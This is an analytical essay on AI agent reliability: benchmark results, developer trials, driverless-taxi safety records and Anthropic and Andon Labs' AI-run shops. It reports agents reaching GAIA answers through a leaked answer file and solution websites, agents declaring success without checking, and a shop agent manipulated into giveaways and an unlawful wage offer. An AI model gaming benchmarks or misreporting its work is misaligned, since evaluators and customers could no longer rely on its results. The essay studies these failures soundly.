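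The published results show the same effect. The least accurate of the 15 agents, at 17%, has the fifth-best outcome consistency, 0.80, because it fails consistently. An agent with 50% accuracy has the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55.

The score measures consistency separately from accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues intended. Knowing that an agent always fails at the same tasks is useful, because a company can keep those tasks away from it. But the slow rise in this score does not mean that agents have improved equally slowly at finishing the same job correctly every day, because that also depends on accuracy, which has risen quickly.

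### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. One may always fail on the same identifiable tasks, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Engineers can debug the first agent or put guardrails around it much more easily. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent. But they call the argument that reliability might therefore take care of itself as models improve "practically vacuous", because agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

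This reply explains why a company should measure reliability now, but it doesn't show how long the problem will last. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan address this more directly in *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study. They think high-stakes work without supervision needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and that agents based on language models are not on track to reach it. They admit that extending the current trend in a straight line would bring reliability to 100% in three years, but they reject this projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

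That expectation is compatible with rapid progress. In Ord's model, reducing failures tenfold on a task of fixed length requires a 50% horizon about ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite, each tenfold reduction takes about 23 months. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at some job today would reach 99.9% in just under four years. Opus 4.5's success rate on short tasks was well below what Ord's model predicts, which suggests that this timeline is optimistic. If some tasks need an ability that the agent lacks, making fewer random mistakes won't be enough to complete them.

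### Mistakes in the reliability study

The final version of the study corrects several errors, which Princeton describes on the tracker. The original formula for outcome consistency divided an estimate of the variation between attempts by the maximum possible variation. With five attempts, the estimate was too large by a factor of 5/4, so the formula gave a negative number whenever the attempts disagreed, and the software replaced it with zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one close to 50:50. The blog post, which used this formula, reported scores from 30% to 75%. The corrected scores, for a slightly different set of models, run from 55% to 87%.

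The team also found and blocked three ways for agents to reach the GAIA answers. A file in a directory the agents could open contained the correct answer, the names of other files revealed which benchmark they were taking, and some agents went straight to websites with copies of the solutions.

Another fault had the opposite effect. The scaffold was missing a software component, which made agents fail every task that included an Excel spreadsheet. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models couldn't handle spreadsheets.

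The general result was the same after these corrections and the addition of newer models. The new models were noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Still, the consistency scores changed, which is a good reason not to put much weight on their exact values.

### Tests on realistic work

GAIA and τ-bench contain fairly short tasks, but *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. The team, led by the University of California, Berkeley, worked with more than 250 experts in 55 fields, including law, radiology and manufacturing. Agents get the input files and the professional software, and programs compare most of their results with a hidden reference. An agent passes only if it earns full credit.

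The best system in June 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, passed 24.0% of the tasks in the new benchmark. It scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established test of command-line work, but only 23.3% on the new benchmark's tasks that don't need a graphical desktop.

In one task, an agent had to choose the better of two readers' markings on each of nine chest X-rays. It produced all the required files in the right format but examined only a few images closely, then relied on rules of thumb and the coordinates of the markings. It scored 0.33. In another task, it had to reproduce an animation about 14 seconds long but delivered one that lasted four seconds.

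These failures are hard to blame on the customer, since the agents had the files and software, needed nobody's approval and did not depend on an organisation changing how it worked. The newcomer test is still incomplete because the experts did the original projects in familiar surroundings and without the benchmark's five-hour limit, although only 3.8% of runs reached that limit.

Scores have risen quickly since June. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported a new best result in July, and two leaderboards published by the AI data company Snorkel, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, give later ones:

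| | Public tasks | Best system | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 152 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% |
| July 2026 | 152 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 30.6% |
| Autumn 2026, original version | 147 | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2% |
| Autumn 2026, version 1.1 | 122 | Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw | 45.9% |

The last step in the table exaggerates the improvement because the tasks changed. Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the original version and 43.4% on version 1.1, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% and 42.6%. The rise from 24.0% to 38.2% is more informative. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all five tasks that were later dropped, leaving them out would have raised its score by less than one percentage point.

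Some of the failures in June therefore reflected temporary limits, unless the newer models had trained on the public tasks. Sun and colleagues keep about 90% of their tasks private to guard against this, but these scores all come from public tasks. Snorkel also helps to fund the benchmark.

News reports of such scores go out of date quickly. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) appeared on 24 July, nine days after Berkeley RDI reported a pass rate above 30%.

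*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 everyday and professional computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Emails and messages arrive while the agent is working and may change what it has to do. When a task has missing or conflicting information, the agent can ask a simulated user for help, which is one of the conditions for a fair newcomer test. Two people independently completed each task before the team accepted it, so the tasks are possible with the information provided.

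Claude Opus 4.8, the best system in the original results, completed 20.6% of the tasks. It had scored 83.5% on an earlier version of the benchmark, whose tasks took people about two minutes. Agents could usually operate the software, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they could have asked, and did not check their results. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors. These are mostly failures of the agent rather than its surroundings, though a better scaffold might have forced it to check its work.

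Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and Opus 4.8 earned an average of 54.8% of the available credit. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would have completed fewer than one task in ten million. Instead, it completed about one in five and averaged roughly 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed, so its mistakes were heavily concentrated in certain tasks.

Snorkel AI lists a later score of 44.3% for Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark, more than twice the original best. An organisation that rejected computer-using agents because of the first result would have been right about the system it tested, but would soon have needed to test again.

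The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the AI company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. At the benchmark's release, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. All the models in the table above came out later, so that score is a starting point for measuring progress but weak evidence about current agents.

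### Changing only the model or only the scaffold

Sun and colleagues also tested how much of an agent's performance comes from its model. When they kept the OpenClaw scaffold and changed the model, the pass rate ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 percentage points. When they kept the model and changed the scaffold, the spread was 4.9 points with GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7. They conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of scaffold.

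This comparison favours the model. They tried over a dozen models, some of them weak, but only three to five scaffolds, all of them competitive, and a larger and more varied group will usually have a wider spread. They also left out GPT-5.4, whose results elsewhere in the paper look very different:

| | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 21.1% |

Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the pass rate by 16.8 points in Codex but only 0.6 in OpenClaw. A company that used GPT-5.4 in Codex could have almost tripled its pass rate by switching to GPT-5.5 or by keeping GPT-5.4 and changing the scaffold.

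If that company had tried only the newer model, it would have concluded that GPT-5.4 lacked the necessary abilities, but the OpenClaw results show that it had most of them. A successful rerun with a better model is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than it seems, because the better model may succeed despite a scaffold that limited the old one. An investigator needs to change the scaffold as well to find the cause. This is one pair of models on one benchmark, and the low score in Codex could come from a fault that was easy to fix, though that would still be an external cause.

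### Sorting failures by type

Researchers can also look for the causes of failure in traces, the records of what an agent did at each step. Sun and colleagues had language models sort the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The models attributed 47% of the failures to a poor approach (such as choosing the wrong method or giving up early), 31% to a lack of understanding (mainly of the professional field), and 22% to faulty execution. The analysis excluded runs that ran out of time or computing resources, so the percentages don't show how often such limits caused a failure. The model that first analysed each run also worked from a shortened log rather than the full transcript.

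MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a more general scheme. Its developers derived it from over 1,600 traces of agents built with seven different frameworks. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, communication between agents or with their environment, and checking of results. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied it to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in companies' computer systems. They used one agent design with three different models:

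| | Share of faults identified | Types of failure per failed run | Runs that lost the conversation history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

MAST classes loss of conversation history as a fault in system design, but here the problem disappeared with the strongest model while the design stayed the same. The names of MAST's groups therefore don't show whether a failure came from the model or the scaffold. Finding the cause requires changing one while keeping the other fixed.

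How often a type of failure occurs doesn't show how often it causes a run to fail. MAST classifies repeated steps as a type of failure, but more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs included them. An engineer diagnosing an outage often has good reason to check the same measurement twice.

Sebin and colleagues find that incorrect verification, in which an agent declares success without properly checking, is the strongest predictor of failure. In Gemini 3 Flash, it was 52% more common in failed runs than in successful ones. This link is partly true by definition, because an agent that confidently submits a wrong answer has not checked it well enough. The article also lists incorrect verification as "fatal" in one place and as recoverable in another.

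The recommended remedy is still sensible. The scaffold could keep the agent from finishing until an independent signal, such as a cleared alarm, confirmed the repair. Sebin and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which better prompts improved performance by up to about 15.6%, while changes to the system's structure improved it by up to 53%. If gains of that size are common, many failures that look like model weaknesses could be fixed without a new model. But those experiments involved other systems, and the figures are the largest gains, so a typical company should expect less.

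### METR's trial with experienced developers

The tests above measure agents working alone, but many deployments give AI to a person who checks its work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 software developers who had contributed to large, established open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

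Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the tools slowed these developers down on these tasks, but the reason is less clear. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reviewing and correcting its code, which suggests that the models weren't reliable enough. But the projects also had unwritten standards that the models had no access to, and the developers knew the code so well that an assistant had less to add. A human newcomer to the project might also have slowed them down.

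The developers' mistaken impression is also a reason to doubt the McKinsey respondents who said AI had made them more productive.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. For developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, and both intervals include no effect.

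METR considered even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. It concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much, and it began to redesign the experiment.

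The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore poor evidence of a lasting limit. The later trial doesn't prove that better models ended the slowdown, since the developers also had months to learn the tools. To separate these explanations, METR would have had to give some of the experienced users the old models again, and few developers would have agreed to that.

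## Deployed systems followed over time

A few AI systems have been in public use long enough to leave a record of how often they fail. For decades, engineers have kept such records for aircraft, weapons and other machines, partly to find out whether a new machine's early faults are going away.

### Reliability growth

A new machine tends to fail often at first, because nobody has yet found all its faults. Failures become rarer as engineers find and remove them, and this fall in the failure rate is called reliability growth. A standard way to measure it is the Crow-AMSAA model, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, where the method originated, according to ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*. In this model, the expected number of failures by time t is:

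N(t) = λt^β

The failure rate at any moment is the slope of this curve, λβt^(β−1), where λ sets the scale. The rate falls over time if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and rises if β is above 1.

Suppose a system fails 10 times in its first 1,000 hours. If β is 0.5, then λ is 10 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.316, and the expected number of failures by 10,000 hours is 0.316 × √10,000, or about 32. Other values of β give very different results from the same start:

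| β | Expected failures by 10,000 hours | Failures per 1,000 hours, at 1,000 hours | Failures per 1,000 hours, at 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 316 | 15 | 47 |

In the top row, the total number of failures more than triples while the failure rate falls by two thirds, so someone who only counted incidents would think the system was getting worse. The improvement is slow, since with β at 0.5 it takes 100 times as many hours of use to cut the failure rate to a tenth.

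The formula cannot represent a permanent limit, because if β is below 1 the failure rate keeps falling towards zero. Suppose that, of the 5 failures per 1,000 hours in the top row, 1 comes from an ability the system will never have and engineers can gradually remove the other 4. The rate at 10,000 hours would then be about 2.3 instead of 1.6, which is easy to miss when there are few failures. By 100,000 hours it would be 1.4 instead of 0.5, and the levelling off would be much clearer. It therefore takes a longer record to show which failures remain than to show that early faults are going away.

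Chance can also hide the trend. *NHPP power law*, a page in an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives 13 simulated failure times for a system whose β is 0.4, so it was improving throughout. After the ninth failure, the system ran for more than 8,000 hours without another, then failed four times in about 3,200 hours. An owner watching those last four failures would probably have concluded that something had gone wrong.

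The model also assumes that somebody keeps fixing the system. Once the fixes stop, NIST treats the failure rate as constant. Use alone does not improve a system that cannot learn from it, so there was no reason to expect the New York chatbot to get better just because it stayed online for two years.

The comparison is misleading if the system is given harder work or its model is replaced, and AI companies tend to make both changes often. If the owner of the system in the top row gives it a job at which it fails five times as often, its failure rate goes from 1.6 back up to about 8, though it has lost no ability. Replacing the model may remove old faults and add new ones, so that the record describes two systems. ReliaSoft warns that the Crow-AMSAA model is for tracking reliability within one phase of testing, not across several.

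### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have one of the longest public records of any AI system, and early forecasts about them were badly wrong. In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he expected more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service, a small one in Austin, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car.

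Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, put driverless cars on the road. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's permits that month and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. In December 2024, General Motors stopped paying for Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

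By the newcomer test, the dragging was a failure of the system, since a human driver who had just hit somebody would be unlikely to drive on without checking where that person was. But Cruise's withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the technology had reached its limit, because a competitor in the same city kept operating, much as Boeing kept developing jet airliners after the Comet crashes.

That competitor was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo, about 51 million of them since the end of March. The company publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the results of an earlier peer-reviewed study:

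| Miles without a driver | Fewer crashes with serious injuries | Fewer crashes with airbags deployed | Fewer crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 85% | – | – |
| 170 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220 million | 94% | 82% | – |
| 271 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The first column of percentages is weak evidence of reliability growth because it depends on very few crashes. If 95% fewer means 55 fewer, human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had three. Waymo's figures for the end of March also imply three, so the last rise came from driving further without another serious crash. (Waymo leaves a crash out of this count until it has the police report, so the number may go up.) With only three crashes, chance alone could move the result between about 85% and 99% fewer, and the 56-million-mile result is at the edge of that range.

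Crashes with any injury are far more common, and Waymo's rate of these stayed 82% below the human rate while the distance driven grew by 60%. If the human rate was roughly constant, this is consistent with a β of about 1. Waymo's cars were much safer than human drivers by this measure, but these totals show no sign that they were still improving.

The figure might stay the same even if the software was improving, for two reasons. Waymo was expanding to new places, including Atlanta, so the driving task was changing. The figure also counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 human drivers would have had. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car waiting at a red light can do very little to avoid being hit from behind, so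 part of the rate may remain however well the car drives.

The early record has too little data to fill the gap. Waymo (2023) counted two crashes serious enough to report to the police in its first million driverless miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, later estimated 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. The rate fell from 2 per million miles to 1.3, which gives a β of about 0.89. But if there had been one crash in the first million miles instead of two, β would be 1.06, which means no improvement. The two counts also used different rules for which crashes were reportable.

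### Service areas, remote staff and recalls

Easy locations don't explain why Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, because Waymo compares them with people driving in the same cities on the same types of road, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. IIHS, which has no stake in Waymo, found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. But many human crashes are never reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, and only the count of injury crashes corrects for this.

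Waymo's overall percentage advantage over human drivers depends partly on where its cars drive. In San Francisco, its rate of injury crashes was 90% below the human rate, while in Los Angeles it was 65% below. This is mainly because human drivers had 6.71 such crashes per million miles in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. If Waymo moved cars from Los Angeles to San Francisco, its overall advantage would grow without any change to the software.

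The service areas also limit what the results can show, because they are five American metropolitan areas with little snow and Waymo decides when it is ready to enter each one. Brooks recommends this kind of restriction. His claim that engineers will need decades to deal with every rare event on the road is compatible with Waymo's record, since the company can avoid many of those events by choosing where to operate.

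When a Waymo car's software is uncertain what to do, the car can request help from remote staff, who answer questions and suggest a route but, according to the company, do not steer. Cruise's chief executive said in November 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Such help probably does a good deal to help the cars complete trips but much less to prevent collisions, which usually happen too fast for staff to respond. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested confirmation at once that staff responded late, and cars blocked the streets. The outage showed that the cars had relied on remote staff for help at dark signals, which human drivers treat as four-way stops and get through on their own.

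Recalls, which for driverless cars are usually software updates, show what happened to individual faults. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart because it was being towed at an odd angle and the software misjudged where it would go. Waymo corrected the software and issued a recall. Another fault was harder to fix. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, several of them after the company had updated its software to prevent this, and Waymo issued a recall in December. A failed first fix is weak evidence of a lasting limit, but it is a good reason not to assume a fault is gone because a fix has been announced.

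### Project Vend

Driverless taxis have had the same basic job for years, but Project Vend followed a newer kind of system, an agent running a business, while nearly everything about it changed. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the shop.

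The agent lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Employees also talked it into giving discounts. After one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also claimed that it would put on a blue blazer and deliver products in person.

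Anthropic thought many of these mistakes happened because Claude needed more scaffolding, meaning better prompts and business tools, and suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please. It also expected better models to help. By the newcomer test, most of the failures were due to the model. A new shop assistant would not need special software to accept $100 for a $15 product, but might well need records of what the stock had cost.

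In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop did much better, but for several possible reasons:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Tools | Web search, notes, email, messages | Also a web browser, customer records, the cost of each item, payment links and reminders |
| New product requests | Quick price, often too low | Required checks of price and delivery time |
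| Other agents | None | A "CEO" agent and one that designed merchandise |
| Customers | Pressed constantly for discounts | Began to tire of it |
| Result | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks by the end |

Anthropic considered the required checks among the most effective changes. It was less impressed with the CEO agent, which was supposed to impose discipline. After the CEO agent was introduced, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

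Anthropic's judgement about the checks is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. To separate the effects of the model and the scaffold, the company would have had to test each model with both the old and the new tools. Anthropic also says that its employees had partly lost interest in demanding discounts and moved on to other tricks, which may have reduced the shop's losses regardless of the model or the tools.

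Some of those tricks still worked. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal journalists, whom Anthropic let test a machine in their office, persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In the second phase, the agents therefore made good progress in dealing with honest customers but much less in dealing with dishonest ones.

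Andon's simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, is better evidence that the models themselves improved, because successive models get the same kind of task. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French news report, says that every model failed when the test appeared in late 2024, including one that emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 exceeded the human reference score, and later models continued to improve. But Andon found that simulations were not enough, and the real machine did not become profitable until late 2025.

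### An AI-run shop and café

Andon then gave its agents harder jobs. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, which had $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, interviewed applicants and hired staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how another agent, at Andon's Stockholm café, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode.

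After five months, the shop had about $60,000 of its budget left, and its revenue of around $20,000 was no more than the cost of the AI, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The missing $40,000 of budget and the revenue together would cover about $60,000 of spending. Rent alone would come to $37,500, at the $7,500 a month reported in News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), and the AI would bring the total to about $57,500. That would leave almost nothing for stock and wages, which suggests that Andon pays some of the shop's costs separately, so the real loss may be larger than $40,000.

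Luna plainly caused some of the trouble. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training for months, but recommended dismissal only after Andon told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In July another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded this as "no issue".

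A person with the same budget might also have lost money, since new shops often do in their first months, and Andon did not open a second shop with a human manager for comparison. Running the vending machines involved no rent or shop staff. Andon's agents were losing money in early 2025, but they learned to run a vending machine at a profit and then moved on to something much harder. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Andon's businesses were still unprofitable. Someone who saw only the losses at those two dates would miss both the improvement and the move to a harder task.

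Tracking recurring mistakes is more informative than tracking profits. The agents were too generous with discounts in the first phase, with refunds in the second and with late employees in 2026. They also failed to keep to their own decisions, first about discount codes and later about attendance. Both weaknesses persisted through several new models and much new scaffolding, so they are more likely than the invented payment account to reflect lasting limits. But the period is only about 18 months, and the two weaknesses may have different causes. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon, told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in tests, which suggests that developers could train some of the generosity away. The failure to keep to decisions is closer to the lack of continual learning that Patel describes.

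It is also unclear which model made each of Luna's mistakes. Stan identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while News Anyway reports that Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 by July. Both could be right, because Petersson had told KTVU, in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, that Andon would switch to new models as they came out. Switching is sensible for running a shop, but it makes it harder to find out why the shop fails. Andon did replay the dismissal case with seven models, which comes closer to a fair comparison because every model had to deal with the same late employee.

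### Agents with limited authority

Few companies give an agent as much freedom as Andon does. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, looked at agents in use at banks, manufacturers, retailers and other companies, and found that most work within strict limits. At the American utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, but engineers review the results and make the decisions. The ride-hailing company Lyft lets its agents decide how to handle simpler customer complaints, but sends complaints about fraud or safety to people.

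These limits serve the same purpose in office work as service areas and remote staff do for driverless taxis. They let a company use a system that is good at most of a job without relying on it for the rest. They also make a deployment's success weaker evidence about the model, because the people who set the limits kept the hardest cases away from it.

Many of the companies had also spent years on preparation. The football club Tottenham Hotspur took about two years to combine its customer records and replace separate systems before launching an agent to answer fans' questions. If such an agent works where an earlier one would have failed, the clean records may explain the success as much as the newer model does. Lorica cautions that most of the published results come from the companies or their suppliers. His examples also describe systems that reached regular use, so they can't show how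 many similar projects never did. At Wood Mackenzie, one of the firms he describes, 88% of the proofs of concept for AI stopped short of wide use.

### Software output

Software development has fewer of these obstacles than almost any other work, so better models should improve results there first. METR's trials measured how long individual tasks took, but a firm cares more about the finished product.

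In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. Most of the extra code did not lead to extra releases.

The code may have been fine, because people also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what they find before a release. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release (an invented figure) and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180%. Each release then takes 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77%, of the work it took before, so the same staff can produce 1 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.3, times as many releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain.

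The 36% was chosen to match the result, so the example shows only that a bottleneck could explain it. Models may instead be writing more code than a task needs, with people spending the time they saved correcting it. Programmers may also be attempting things they would have skipped before, or putting more into each release.

The slow part of the work could be caused by the model or by the organization using it. If people review every line because the model makes mistakes they can't predict, the model is causing the delay, and a more reliable one would let them review less. If a bank releases software four times a year because its rules require it, a better model won't change the schedule. Researchers could learn more by following the same teams for several years and recording which model they used and how long each stage took. If the models were causing the delay, review time should fall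 as they improve.

### Revenue as a test

AI companies' revenue is a much broader measure of usefulness. Patel complained in December 2025 that models were becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predicted. He pointed out that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and thought firms would spend trillions on models that could do the same work.

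His claim that revenue was four orders of magnitude too low exaggerated the gap. Four orders of magnitude below even $30 trillion is $3 billion, but OpenAI's finance chief put that company's annualised revenue alone at over $20 billion in 2025. Compared with a few trillion dollars, the shortfall was still enormous, but closer to two orders of magnitude.

Revenue has reportedly grown very quickly since then. Axios reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, citing one unnamed source. These figures are unaudited, and an annualised figure multiplies a recent period's sales to cover a full year, so it can be well above what a growing company has earned. Companies may also differ in how they count sales made through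 partners.

Taken at face value, the figures in the two reports add up to about $135 billion a year. Patel predicted that models would start earning hundreds of billions by 2030, so usefulness, as he measured it, has grown faster than he seems to have expected. But $135 billion is less than a twentieth of $3 trillion. He is still right on the narrower point that firms were not buying AI as though it could replace skilled workers in general.

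Rapid revenue growth is hard to reconcile with the view that nearly all deployments fail, since customers eventually stop paying for tools that don't help them. But fear of falling behind can keep a weak project going for a while, and a company that pays for a trial adds to an AI developer's revenue even if the trial fails. Andon Market's AI, for example, cost about $20,000 in five months, roughly what customers spent in the shop. The full AI bill counts as revenue for Anthropic, even though the shop is losing money. Revenue can also understate usefulness, because competition pushes prices down and customers keep much of the benefit.
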